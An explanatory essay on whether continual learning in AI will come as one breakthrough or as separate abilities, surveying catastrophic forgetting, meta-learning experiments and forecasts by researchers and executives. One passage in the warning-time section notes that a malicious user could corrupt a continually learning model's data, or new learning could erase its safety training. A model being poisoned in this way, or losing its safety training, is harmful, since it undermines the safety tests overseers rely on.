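# Is continual learning one breakthrough or a family of partial capabilities?

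## What continual learning is, and what would make it one breakthrough

Continual learning is a system's ability to keep improving from experience throughout its use, without losing what it already knew. People do this all their lives, but most artificial intelligence (AI) models in public use do not, including the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models, freeze them and release them, and conversations with users do not change them. Researchers have worked on the problem since the late 1980s. Interest has surged again in the past two years, partly because people disagree about the form a solution would take. The ability might come all at once from a single discovery, arrive as several limited abilities that improve at different speeds, or need no discovery of its own.

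### Where a language model can hold something new

A language model is a neural network, a very large web of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights start out random. During training, the network repeatedly predicts the next word of a text, and after each batch of predictions a computer shifts the weights slightly towards values that would have made the right words more likely. Developers then run shorter rounds of training to shape the model's behaviour, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of the model's answers as the training signal.

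After that they freeze the weights and release the model. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, notes that telling a chatbot it did a good job therefore doesn't change its weights. For now, this partly protects the model. If every exchange altered it, hostile users could push it towards racism, and enough updates from even friendly users would probably erode its original training.

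That leaves a released model with two places for anything new, the context window and the weights.

The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has supplied. Its size varies by model. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, since superseded, could take in about 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 25 novels. A model can get better at a task by using material in the window, such as a few worked examples, which researchers call in-context learning. The weights don't change, so the improvement normally ends with the session. Many chatbots seem to remember their users from one week to the next because software around the model saves notes in a database and later puts the relevant ones back into the window. Transformer compares this arrangement to the film *Memento*, whose hero cannot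 form new memories and tattoos clues on himself.

Developers can update a model's weights after release by training it further, and they can do this in several ways. They can continue the original training and mix in old examples to preserve old abilities, which is called replay. They can freeze the model and train a small set of extra weights on top, called an adapter, of which LoRA is the most common kind. They can use distillation, which trains the model to give the same answers without a document in its context window as it gave with the document there. Or they can use test-time training, which updates some weights on the material at hand while the model is in use. The model can then use what it has absorbed without looking anything up, and *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the effect may extend beyond the case that produced the update. These methods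 require extra computation and suitable training material. They also reduce people's control over what the model retains. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, warns that information is hard to inspect or delete once it is in the weights.

### The original demonstration of forgetting

The obvious way to update a frozen model is to keep training it on new material, but in 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed how this can go wrong.

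McCloskey and Cohen's network was tiny. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, rebuilt it with 28 input units, 50 units in the middle and 24 output units, with 2,600 connections in total. The input was a sum such as 1+3, and the output was the answer. McCloskey and Cohen first trained the network on the 17 single-digit additions that contain a one, until it made no mistakes. Then they trained it on the 17 that contain a two, and kept testing it on the ones. It got 57% of the ones right after one pass through the twos, and 30% after two. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, a review of the decade of work that followed, reports that the score fell to 20% within five passes and 1% after five more, and that by the fifteenth pass the network got none right.

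French compares the result with a 1959 experiment in which volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the old pairs gradually. The network's sudden, severe loss became known as catastrophic forgetting.

Neural networks forget in this way partly because of what makes them useful. A network uses the same connections for 1+3 and 2+3, and this sharing lets it generalize to cases it has not met. But while it trains on the twos, each adjustment reduces the error on the twos without accounting for the damage to the ones. When McCloskey and Cohen drew problems at random from the whole set, the same kind of network learned all of them, so the forgetting came from the order of training rather than a lack of capacity. This is one reason developers like to collect their data first and train on a mixture. The general problem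 of making a system open to new information without letting it disrupt the old is known as the trade-off between plasticity and stability.

Hetherington and Seidenberg doubted that the loss was as complete as it looked. In their replication, the network fell from 16 correct answers to 2.8 within five passes, much as before. They then retrained it on the ones together with a new set, the threes, and after three passes the score on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3%. This rebound alone is weak evidence that the network had retained the ones, because it learned the threes about as quickly over the first five passes. Over 25 passes, though, it made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes, so its weights still held some trace of the ones.

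Sources disagree about how far a result from 2,600 connections carries over to models with billions. Transformer describes catastrophic forgetting as no less inevitable in modern language models, and mentions some evidence that larger ones may forget more. Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay on a research blog, takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that developers already train language models in successive stages on very different material, which would not work if each stage wiped out the one before. That is a good argument, but it only covers training in which developers choose the data and its order, and a model that learned from whatever its users gave it would not have that help. Forgetting also persists under controlled conditions. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* cites losses in reasoning and reading comprehension when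 researchers trained language models on one set of instructions after another.

### Four abilities under one name

Suppose an accountant starts work at a new firm. In her second week, she remembers what the partners decided at the previous week's meeting. Within a month, she can use the firm's in-house software, which she had never seen before. She learns that her manager wants two-line summaries and hates attachments, and she writes to him accordingly. Meanwhile, she gets no worse at bookkeeping. Her colleagues would call all of this settling in, but for an AI system these are four separate achievements.

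Persistent memory means keeping information from one session and using it in later ones, as she does when she recalls the meeting. Skill acquisition means becoming able to do a kind of task that training did not cover, as she does when she learns to run the software. Personalization means adjusting to one user or organisation, as she does to her manager. Resistance to forgetting means keeping old abilities while learning new things, as she does with her bookkeeping.

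The first two are easy to confuse because a system that lacks either will fail at the same task. *Cortex* (2026), a paper on moving information from the context window into the weights, offers a way to separate them by testing the model with and without the relevant material in its window. If the model does well only with the material, it has a memory problem, and anything that restores the material will help. If it does badly both times, it may lack a capability, like an accountant who cannot run the software even with the manual open in front of her.

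Personalization requires more than storing facts about a person. *RADE* (2026), a proposal for controlling deployed language models, calls a memory system without a policy "uncontrolled persistence".

Unlike the other three, resistance to forgetting adds nothing on its own, since a frozen model has it perfectly. It matters only in a system that is also learning, and such a system can forget even if its weights never change. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on one small language model, including one that rewrites only the model's instructions. Accuracy on questions about company finances rose by almost 40% while that method was working on them, then fell nearly to its starting level once the method moved on to biology.

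Some systems already have one of these abilities without the rest. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), a language model with frozen weights handled simulated banking requests while a program turned each episode into short written rules for later use. When the only feedback was whether each request had succeeded, the success rate rose to 1.6 times that of the same model without such a memory. With corrections, it rose to 2.6 times, and the model solved 22 of the 84 tasks that it had never managed before. These results call for some caution because they cover one test domain and the paper comes from a company, Memco. It is also debatable whether a written rule amounts to a new skill. Still, any improvement came from the memory, since the model itself did not change.

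### Four things "one breakthrough" can mean

When somebody calls continual learning one breakthrough, the phrase can carry any of four claims:

- The abilities share one mechanism, so that the same process produces all of them.
- The abilities share one bottleneck, a single obstacle that has to go before any of them can work well.
- The abilities arrive at about the same date.
- Their arrival causes a jump in usefulness.

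Each of these can be true while the other three are false, though they are easy to confuse. Suppose the accountant's firm also uses an AI assistant.

Suppose a model's developer finds a way to retrain it every night on the day's work. In principle, this one procedure can supply memory, personalization, new skills and resistance to forgetting. In practice, memory is delayed until computing gets cheaper, personalization until the developer has permission to train on private mail, new skills until there is a reliable signal of whether the work was good, and resistance to forgetting until tests can catch a lost ability in time. The four abilities arrive over eight years, and each helps a little. They share a mechanism, but they have different bottlenecks and arrival dates, and they don't produce a single jump in capability.

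In another version of the story, the four abilities share only a bottleneck. They all depend on a way for the assistant to judge which of the day's events are worth keeping, and at first nobody can build one. Once somebody does, four different engineering projects become possible (a note system, a training method, a user profile, a safeguard for old skills), and they finish years apart with modest results.

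Capabilities may share a release date only because of marketing. A company could put four features into one release, and customers might hardly notice that they were developed independently.

Finally, a single ability can produce a jump in usefulness. If an audit takes three weeks and the assistant loses track of the work after two days, the firm cannot use it for audits at all. A plain file of notes that kept it on track for all three weeks might make it worth a salary, even though it had learned no new skill and the other abilities were no closer to being achieved.

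Evidence for one claim therefore shouldn't be counted as evidence for another. If a single training method improved both memory and skill in an experiment, that would support a shared mechanism, but it wouldn't show when either ability will be good enough to matter.

### What the answer means for warning time

How much warning developers and regulators get depends mostly on the claims about dates and usefulness. If one discovery let frozen models remember, pick up skills and adapt to their users without losing what they had already learned, experience with earlier models would be a poor guide to the new ones, and all the consequences would arrive at once. If the abilities come in pieces, a company can release a model with persistent memory and fix what goes wrong before anyone adds the ability to learn new skills.

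The computer scientist Yejin Choi pointed out at Davos, according to Transformer, that safety tests on a model may no longer be valid if the model keeps learning after them. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes two ways a safe model could drift. A malicious user could feed it corrupted data, or new learning could accidentally erase its safety training. The second would be the same kind of forgetting as in the 1989 result, with the model losing its safety training instead of the ones addition facts.

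Even if continual learning arrives in pieces, people may not get good warning. A person can read an assistant's notes and delete a bad one, but changes in the weights are much harder to inspect, so slow progress in learning through weight changes might give less usable warning than its pace suggests. Even one partial ability can also suddenly change what a system is good for, as the audit case shows.

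There are three main views about how continual learning will come. The first is that a single missing ability keeps AI from becoming truly general, and that supplying it would bring a sudden jump. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, lean towards at least the first half of this view when they call the lack of continual learning a major bottleneck. The second is that continual learning is a family of partial abilities that will improve separately. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* comes close to this view when it concludes that continual learning "is not a single capability". The third is that no separate breakthrough is necessary because, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues, continued scaling of present systems will produce something indistinguishable from the way people learn.

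## The case that one missing ability holds AI back

Dwarkesh Patel came to the subject as a user of language models rather than a researcher. By June 2025 he had spent more than a hundred hours trying to make them useful for his podcast by having them tidy transcripts, pick clips to post and help write essays. Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, rates them five out of ten at this work, an impressive start in his view. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people can.) But he complained that the models stayed at that level, while his human editors had become very good by noticing small things for themselves.

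He builds this into an argument about the whole economy, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People are valuable at work mainly because they improve at their particular job. They build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small efficiencies.
2. Language models don't improve this way. Users can rewrite the instructions, but otherwise they are stuck with what the model could do on release.
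3. Models therefore can't fill most office jobs, however well they do single tasks.
4. At some point developers will solve continual learning, and models will then learn on the job as people do.
5. Copies of a model can pool what they learn, which people can't, so one model could learn every job at once.

Patel concludes that solving continual learning will bring "a huge discontinuity" in the value of models. He thinks a model that learned from all its copies might soon amount to a superintelligence, even without further improvements to its algorithms. If AI progress had stopped when he was writing, with models still lacking this ability, he expected that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

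Under premise 4, AI entirely lacks the ability to learn continually today and will fully have it after one breakthrough. The first three premises could all be true even if AI gained this ability in parts.

### What Patel's examples have in common

Patel supports premise 2 with an imaginary music school. When a student makes her first mistake on the saxophone, the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes become, but users have to teach language models this way.

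Developers can train a missing skill into a model in advance by having thousands of copies attempt the same simulated task. Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, argues that this suits programming, where every copy can work on identical files. But nobody can replay a court case or an election a thousand times. In such fields, a model would have to learn from a small amount of real experience.

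His examples don't all concern the same ability, though. When he wrote an essay with a model, its early suggestions were bad. After he rewrote a paragraph himself, the model picked up his style and became useful, then lost the style when the session ended. Losing the style is a failure of memory and personalization, since the model did well while the material was in its context window. The saxophone student has all the notes in front of her and still can't play, so she lacks a skill.

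The two kinds of example also have different proposed remedies. For the essays, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, suggests loading a set of edited samples into the context window before starting. His answer to the saxophone example is less convincing. He says that with enough work he could write a program to make a robot play the saxophone, but this would produce the music without the model learning the instrument.

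Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to the essay, doubts that continual learning is an ability a model either has or lacks. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning could do much the same for a model. In his view, models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each example, but both weaknesses are matters of degree and are shrinking.

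Patel, too, expects the ability to arrive gradually. He predicts that companies will release a broken early version well before anyone solves the whole problem. In 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gave even odds for the end of 2028, because he expected AI to be speeding up AI research by then. Even his scenario has developers reach the ability in steps, retraining a model on workplace data every week and later every day. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, was more open to a sudden breakthrough. He called this the sort of limitation that holds until somebody discovers "a magic trick", as happened when reinforcement learning made models better at reasoning step by step.

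So Patel's discontinuity is mainly a claim about usefulness. It also depends on premise 5, which raises another technical problem. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel acknowledges that merging thousands of altered copies into the main model is different from updating one customer's copy, and may be harder. A company could solve only the updating problem and have assistants that each learn well, but no single model that learns every job.

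### A learner instead of a finished expert

Ilya Sutskever, who runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, argued for this view on different grounds on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025. He thinks the term AGI has set the wrong target. He argued that a human isn't an AGI because any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning instead. The system he has in mind is like a superintelligent 15-year-old who knows little but is eager to become a programmer or a doctor.

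On this view, learning is central, but a sudden jump is less likely, because even a brilliant teenager needs time to become a doctor. Sutskever expects deployment to include a period of trial and error. He thinks very rapid economic growth could follow, but he declined to say how rapid, because the world is large and different parts of it move at different speeds.

He also identifies a more specific obstacle than Patel does. He said that nobody yet knows how to build the system he describes, and that "a lot hinges on understanding reliable generalization", meaning the ability to apply what one has learned to unfamiliar situations. Unreliable generalization is a plausible shared bottleneck. An assistant that generalized as well as a person would need fewer corrections to learn a manager's taste and less practice to learn new software. Its memory would improve much less, because recording what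 the partners decided last week requires hardly any generalization.

### What Nadella said about winning

Earlier that month, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel had put the pooling argument to Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft. If copies of one model learn every job and combine what they learn, he asked, won't the leading company dominate the market? Nadella used the phrase "game set match" in his answer, which makes it sound as if whoever solves continual learning wins.

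Nadella applied the phrase only to a world in which a single model was the only one in broad use, saw all the data and learned continuously. He said this wasn't the world he saw. Programmers already used several models, and he didn't expect any one model to get the benefit of continual learning in every field, country and type of business. In his version, the winner needs nearly all the experience as well as the ability to learn from it. When Patel quoted the phrase in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he applied it only to a complete solution that arrived suddenly, which he didn't expect.

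An incomplete advantage could still affect how companies behave. In August 2026, Patel argued that the best model would attract the most demanding work, learn the most from it and pull further ahead. He pointed out that Anthropic had used its Mythos model internally for four months before releasing it. Once models learn mainly from use, a company that waited that long would lose four months of experience, so it would have a reason to release its strongest model sooner.

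### Hassabis's list

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its chief executive as of January 2026, seems to support the single-breakthrough view only in part. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, quotes him as saying that AGI may need "one or two more big breakthroughs". But Hassabis went on to name at least four things: continual learning, better memory, more efficient context windows, and better long-term reasoning and planning. Perhaps he expects some of them to share a solution, or perhaps he was speaking loosely. He also said that scaling up existing methods might be enough, though he leaned against it.

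He was more definite about personalization. He said that keeping a user's data in the context window was only a beginning, and that ideally the model itself would change over time, which nobody had worked out how to do.

In January he put AGI five to ten years off. By October he expected it within two to three years, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, which quotes him as "updating nearer and nearer". His list of unsolved problems has changed much less than his forecast. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that in April he still named continual learning, memory and reasoning as separate problems, and attributes part of his new confidence to progress with AI agents. If continual learning alone determined when AGI arrives, it would be odd for his forecast to change this much without a breakthrough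 in it, unless he believes one is close.

### The prediction for 2026

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, made the boldest forecast when he said, as Transformer reports, that continual learning would get solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026), a blog post that traces the remark to the No Priors podcast, compares continual learning to the first in a row of dominoes. Once it is solved, for instance, a household robot would no longer need to be told every day where the bin is. The comparison is the blogger's, not Douglas's, but it reflects what people tend to expect from a single breakthrough.

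With less than three months of the year left, no major AI company appears to have claimed that this has happened. In August, Patel still described continual learning as a future development. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, an essay written after July 2026, says that continual learning exists only in the software that feeds saved notes back to a model. The results can be clumsy. According to the essay, Claude's memory leads the model to add irrelevant personal details to its answers, such as a user's job search at the end of a reply about fruit flies.

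Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, comes closest to claiming success. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. Even if he is right, that would address only one of the four abilities, and a cure in principle is still far from a commercial model that learns from its users. Douglas's prediction looks unlikely to come true on time, although people could disagree about what counts as "satisfying".

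### How separate parts could still cause a jump

The case for a jump doesn't need premise 4. Suppose that to close a client's books, the accounting firm's assistant must remember earlier decisions, learn the client's software, follow the manager's preferences and stay good at bookkeeping. If each ability works or fails independently, and any one failure ruins the job, the chance of success is the four separate chances multiplied together.

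If every ability works half the time, the assistant succeeds in 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 of its attempts, or about 6%. Now let developers raise the abilities to 0.95 one at a time, perhaps years apart:

| Abilities raised to 0.95 | Chance of success | Gain from the latest improvement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | – |
| One | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Two | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Three | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Four | 0.81 | 0.39 |

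Each improvement multiplies the chance of success by 1.9, so the last one adds more to it than the other three together. If the firm won't hand over the work until the assistant succeeds four times in five, it will do so only after the fourth improvement. Observers might then call the fourth ability the breakthrough, although any of the others would have added as much if it had come last.

The numbers are illustrative, and the jump depends on several assumptions, including that each ability arrives in a single step. If all four improved gradually together, from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the chance of success would go from 6% to 13%, 24%, 41% and 66%. It would still increase steeply, but the firm could see the increase coming.

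The example also assumes that nothing else holds the assistant back. A fifth requirement stuck at 0.5 would keep the final figure at 41%. Greenblatt thought in 2025 that something other than learning on the job was the main limit on most useful tasks, and that models often failed at programming because they were confused or poor at acting on their own. Jobs also differ in what they need. Work that requires only memory and sound bookkeeping would reach 90% as soon as those two abilities were ready, so across an economy the single large jump might become many smaller ones.

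People can also cover for a missing ability. Suppose three abilities are at 0.95 and memory is still at 0.5, but a junior employee catches nine out of ten of the assistant's memory lapses. Memory then effectively works 95% of the time, and the firm gets its 81% without a better model. When better memory arrives, it saves the employee time but doesn't transform the assistant's results. Mowshowitz expects companies to do much of this, building around what models can do instead of giving up when the models don't fit a job designed for a person.

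Whether that works depends on how hard the help is to give. An employee can remind an assistant of last week's decision in a sentence, but she may not be able to put six months of acquired judgement into words. Patel could have kept correcting a model that was technically able to rewrite his transcripts, but he hired a person to do the job instead.

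## The case that one general learning mechanism could supply every form

Patel describes what continual learning would do for a model, but not how it would work. Some machine-learning researchers propose meta-learning as the mechanism. They train a system to be good at learning, so that remedies for forgetting, slow learning and poor memory emerge from training rather than being designed separately. If this worked in general, a single procedure could produce all four abilities, as the strongest version of the shared-mechanism claim holds.

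### A loop inside a loop

Meta-learning takes the ordinary cycle of examples and weight updates and puts it inside a second loop.

1. A developer picks a few tasks, such as recognizing several handwritten characters, and some starting weights.
2. In the inner loop, the network learns the tasks one after another, updating its weights as it goes.
3. The developer tests the updated network on the latest task and on earlier ones.
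4. In the outer loop, a computer traces the errors back through the inner updates and works out how a different starting point would have reduced them. It makes that change, and the process begins again with other tasks.

Let W be the weights that the inner loop changes, and θ the weights that only the outer loop changes. If the network sees the examples S in order, it ends with the weights W′ = U(W, θ, S), where U stands for the whole run of inner updates. The outer loop then looks for the W and θ that give the lowest average value, over many sets of tasks, of

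error on the new task with (W′, θ) + error on the old tasks with (W′, θ)

McCloskey and Cohen's network had nothing like the second term, so forgetting the ones while learning the twos did not increase the error it was trained to reduce. Suppose one starting point leads to 5% errors on the twos and 90% on the ones, while another leads to 15% and 20%. The first is better if only the twos count. The outer loop would select the second because its error rates add up to 35 rather than 95, so the network is now trained not to forget.

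### Six hundred characters in a row

Javed and White (2019), in *Meta-Learning Representations for Continual Learning*, tested this idea by applying a method called OML to Omniglot, a dataset of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 images of each. The first six layers of their network turned an image into an internal description, and only the outer loop could change them. The last two layers did the learning. The outer loop trained on 963 characters, and the test presented the network with unfamiliar characters from the rest, one after another.

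After 50 characters, OML recognized 64.7% of new images. An ordinary network that kept training on each character in turn scored 4.6%, and one with frozen early layers from conventional training scored 21.2%. OML also beat an ordinary network that saw the images in shuffled order, which scored 54.0%, so it had become faster at learning as well as less forgetful. It still forgot some of what it learned, since its own score rose to 75.1% when the images were shuffled.

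The outer loop's objective also mattered. Javed and White trained a similar network with an outer loop that rewarded fast learning but ignored interference between tasks. This network did about as well as OML on shuffled images but worse on images in sequence.

OML's outer loop also trained the network to activate few units for each image, a remedy that people had previously tried to build in by hand. Each image activated only 3.8% of the units in OML's internal description, compared with 38% after conventional training, so an update for one character disturbed little of what the network used for the others. An older method that forces networks to use few units left 14% of them permanently idle when it activated a similarly small share, whereas OML left none idle.

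*Learning to Continually Learn* (Beaulieu, Frati and colleagues, 2020) extended the test to 600 characters. Its system, ANML, has two networks. The second takes each image as input and turns down parts of the first, an idea borrowed from the chemical signals that regulate brain activity. Each inner loop made 20 updates on a single character, and the outer loop then tested the network on that character and on 64 random images from the whole practice set. In the final test, ANML trained on 9,000 images in sequence, once each, and recognized 63.8% of new ones. When the same images were shuffled, it recognized 71%.

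Beaulieu and colleagues also reported that ANML had a large lead over OML, which scored 18.2%. That lead is doubtful, because Javed and White later fixed a serious bug in their code and said that OML then matched ANML. The small gap between ANML's two scores doesn't depend on the comparison with OML.

A bigger reservation about both systems is that most of the network is frozen during the test, and only the last layer or two can learn. When Beaulieu and colleagues let OML's early layers learn as well, its accuracy after 600 characters fell below 1%, though ANML held up better. Much of what the outer loop had produced was therefore a good fixed way of describing characters, which is useful but falls short of a general ability to learn.

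### In-context learning as a learned algorithm

In OML and ANML, people write the rule by which the inner loop changes the weights. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2023) uses training to learn that rule too. Its network reads a series of labeled images and changes some of its own weights after each one, using a rule encoded in those same weights. The outer loop sets only the starting weights. Later work has applied related ideas to language models that update themselves while reading.

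At the end of the series, the network sees an unlabeled image and has to label it. The researchers reassign the labels for every series, so a character that is number 2 in one may be number 5 in the next. The network therefore can't rely on what it knew beforehand and has to learn the labels from the examples it has just read. Over many series, the outer loop trains it to do this.

If the network reads task A and then task B, the outer loop minimizes

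−log p(A after A) − log p(B after A and B) − log p(A after A and B)

where p is the probability that it gives the correct answer. The third term is the one that penalizes forgetting. When Irie and colleagues left it out, the networks sometimes fell to about 20% on the first task after reading the second, which is what guessing among five answers would give. They also tried digits followed by photographs, from two collections that the outer loop had never used. With the third term, the network scored 81.5% on the digits afterwards, and without it 43.7%. It had scored 75.4% before the photographs, so reading them actually improved its handling of digits.

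Without the third term, the network forgot more as training made it better at learning new tasks. This counts against the idea that general skill at learning will bring the other abilities with it. One mechanism did learn new tasks and retain old ones, but only because the researchers trained it to do both. Personalization would presumably also need its own term, as well as training on many users.

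Irie and colleagues regard the in-context learning of language models as the same thing with a newer name. In their view, a language model's original training on an enormous variety of texts is the outer loop, and reading a prompt is the inner loop. The weights stay fixed while the model reads, but what it computes from the earlier text can still work like a learning algorithm. They think it conceivable that ordinary text contains something like their third term, because remembering the first chapter of a novel, for example, helps to predict the last page. If they are right, every chatbot already contains a fairly general learner, but it has to start over with each new session.

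### Arguments for a single learner

Jeff Clune, who worked on ANML, expects learned methods to replace hand-designed ones because this has happened before in machine learning. Researchers in computer vision used to design by hand the features that a program looked for in an image. Networks that learned their own features performed better once there was enough data and computing power. Learned solutions have also replaced some of the manual work of designing networks and choosing training settings. Most remedies for forgetting, such as penalties for changing important weights, are still designed by hand, and Clune expects learned ones to replace them too. This is part of a wider programme he calls AI-generating algorithms, which has three parts: learning the structure of the network, learning the learning algorithm, and generating the environments in which to practise.

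The pattern is real, but we can't use it to predict when there will be enough data for a given kind of learning. People also still decide what the outer loop can search through. In ANML, for example, Beaulieu and colleagues chose where to put the gating network and which layers to freeze.

*Cumulative Learning*, by Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues, argues for unity by claiming that the alternative can't work. It says a learner has to store information, retrieve it, discard what it no longer needs, generalize, and combine new information with what it already knows. AI researchers have mostly studied these functions in isolation. The paper argues that it is "infeasible to join disparate mechanisms" into one coherent system if their theoretical foundations are incompatible.

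Suppose the accounting firm changes how it depreciates laptops. Its assistant's notes contain the new rule, an adapter trained last month contains the old one, and the manager's profile records that he likes reports to match last year's. The assistant's answer may depend on which of the three has the most influence that day. If the assistant had a single body of knowledge instead, the new rule would replace the old one wherever it applied.

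This is a difficulty, but not an impossibility. Thórisson and colleagues support their claim mainly by appealing to common knowledge in systems engineering, and the claim covers only mechanisms with incompatible foundations. Written notes and a language model at least both use text, and the notes in *Learning on the Job* improved a frozen model without any deeper unification. Existing meta-learning also falls short of Thórisson and colleagues' own standard. OML and ANML both depend on a special training phase, whereas they want a learner that needs no such phase, is always learning and doesn't have to be told where one task ends and another begins.

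Khurram Javed, who developed OML, has since founded Oak Lab with Richard Sutton to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. They start from the big-world hypothesis. As Sequoia Capital summarizes it, the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent can only approximate it and has to keep updating its approximations. Javed and Sutton call synthetic data "a big mistake". Sutton finds the phrase "continual learning" odd because he considers ongoing learning the normal kind. Oak Lab aims to build a system with a trillion weights that keeps learning, stays coherent and runs on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

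If the hypothesis is true, no amount of preparation before release will be enough, including an outer loop that runs once and stops. Javed and White saw this problem in 2019 and named learning without a separate meta-training phase as an important next step. But the hypothesis supports learning that never stops more strongly than it supports a single kind of learning, because an agent in a very big world could keep updating its notes, skills and user profiles with a different method for each.

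It also doesn't establish Sutton's claim that forgetting is "totally curable". Continual backprop, the algorithm he relies on, is best known for addressing loss of plasticity, a network's declining ability to learn new things. In Javed's own results, OML greatly reduces forgetting but falls well short of curing it.

### Longer sequences and unfamiliar tasks

A general learning mechanism should keep working when the sequence of tasks gets longer and the kind of task changes. ANML kept working through 600 tasks, but all of them were character recognition, which its outer loop had also been trained on. Beaulieu and colleagues left entirely new kinds of task to future research.

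Irie and colleagues did test longer sequences. On tasks with two possible answers, where guessing would score 50%, their network's accuracy fell from 92.3% with five tasks to 82.0% with ten and 67.6% with twenty. They also gave a network four tasks from collections that it hadn't practised on, each with five possible answers:

| Task, in order | Accuracy when learned alone | Accuracy after all four |
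|---|---|---|
| Digits 0–4 | 89.7% | 78.9% |
| Photographs | 55.3% | 49.2% |
| Digits 5–9 | 76.1% | 45.4% |
| Clothing | 59.2% | 30.1% |

The network kept most of what it had learned early on but had trouble learning anything further. It scored worst on clothing, which came last, so forgetting caused by later material can't explain that result. It had also scored only 44.3% on the second set of digits just after processing them. The outer loop had improved stability more than plasticity.

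This network averaged 50.9% after the four tasks when it had practised on three collections of images, up from 43.9% when it had practised on two. But when Irie and colleagues put their learner on top of a large pretrained vision model, it scored 68.3% on a simplified version of a standard test. An existing method that also builds on a pretrained model had scored 83.9% on the harder original.

The best evidence that learned rules can transfer comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh et al. found a learning rule by practising only on toy environments, and it achieved what they call non-trivial performance on Atari video games. Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) went much further in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* with DiscoRL, whose outer loop trains a network that sets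 the targets for updating a game-playing agent's behaviour and predictions. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a researcher's summary, the resulting rule averaged 13.86 on Atari, higher than earlier rules designed by people, and also worked on games outside its practice set.

Google Research's *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a post about a 2021 paper, describes learning rules stored in a network's weights as opaque and tied to one domain. DiscoRL's rule weakens that objection because it carries over from one set of games to another. But games have clear scores, unlike most office work, and in the standard Atari test, agents learn each game separately and aren't tested on whether they remember earlier ones.

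The objection that a learned rule would be opaque still holds. Irie and colleagues found it very hard to work out the rule their small network had learned, partly because they would have had to follow 128 changing tables of weights at once. A regulator would then struggle to inspect not only what the system had learned but also the rule it learned by.

### The price of practice

These experiments needed little compute. OML took less than five hours on one graphics processor, and the longest training run by Irie and colleagues took about a day. But the networks were tiny and the tasks short, and the compute needed rises quickly with network size and task length.

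An outer loop has to repeat the whole learning process many times. ANML went through 20,000 rounds of 20 updates each. If each round were a month in an office, 20,000 rounds would take about 1,700 years. Many copies could share the work, but somebody would still have to supply the simulated offices. Tracing errors back through a long series of updates also takes a lot of memory, so Javed and White traced them back only five steps at a time in their character experiments.

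The number of tests is another problem. Irie and colleagues use an objective that includes, after each new task, a test on that task and every earlier one. Two tasks need three tests, three need six, twenty need 210, and six hundred would need 180,300. A computer can run many of these in parallel, and a random sample of old tasks, as in ANML, may be enough.

Other papers reduce the computation or new data that meta-learning needs. *Meta-Learning with Sparse Experience Replay for Lifelong Language Learning* (2020) adapts OML and ANML to text, using a simpler calculation for the outer loop and keeping ANML's gating network frozen. It also brings back replay, one of the hand-designed remedies that meta-learning was supposed to make unnecessary. *MePo* (2026) starts from a pretrained network. It builds practice sequences from the pretraining data, trains the network on each one in order, and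 then adjusts the starting weights using a test on all the classes together. This avoids collecting new data but limits the practice to what the original data contained.

The availability of practice material is therefore likely to affect which abilities arrive first. Patel's contrast between programming and court cases applies to the outer loop too. Personalization, for example, would need records of many users over time, with some sign of whether each was satisfied. A learning rule discovered where practice is plentiful might work just as well where it is scarce, and progress could then come in many fields at once. The transfer from toy environments to Atari is encouraging, but both offer unlimited attempts, so it doesn't test whether a rule would work where practice is scarce.

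One recent system uses a single outer loop to produce a different memory program for each domain. Xiong, Hu and Clune (2026), in *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs*, used GPT-5 to write memory programs for a smaller language model with frozen weights. GPT-5 looked at earlier designs and their results, then wrote and tested new ones, producing 43 designs in 11 rounds. The best designs beat handmade memory systems in all four text-based settings tested, which included household chores and a dungeon game.

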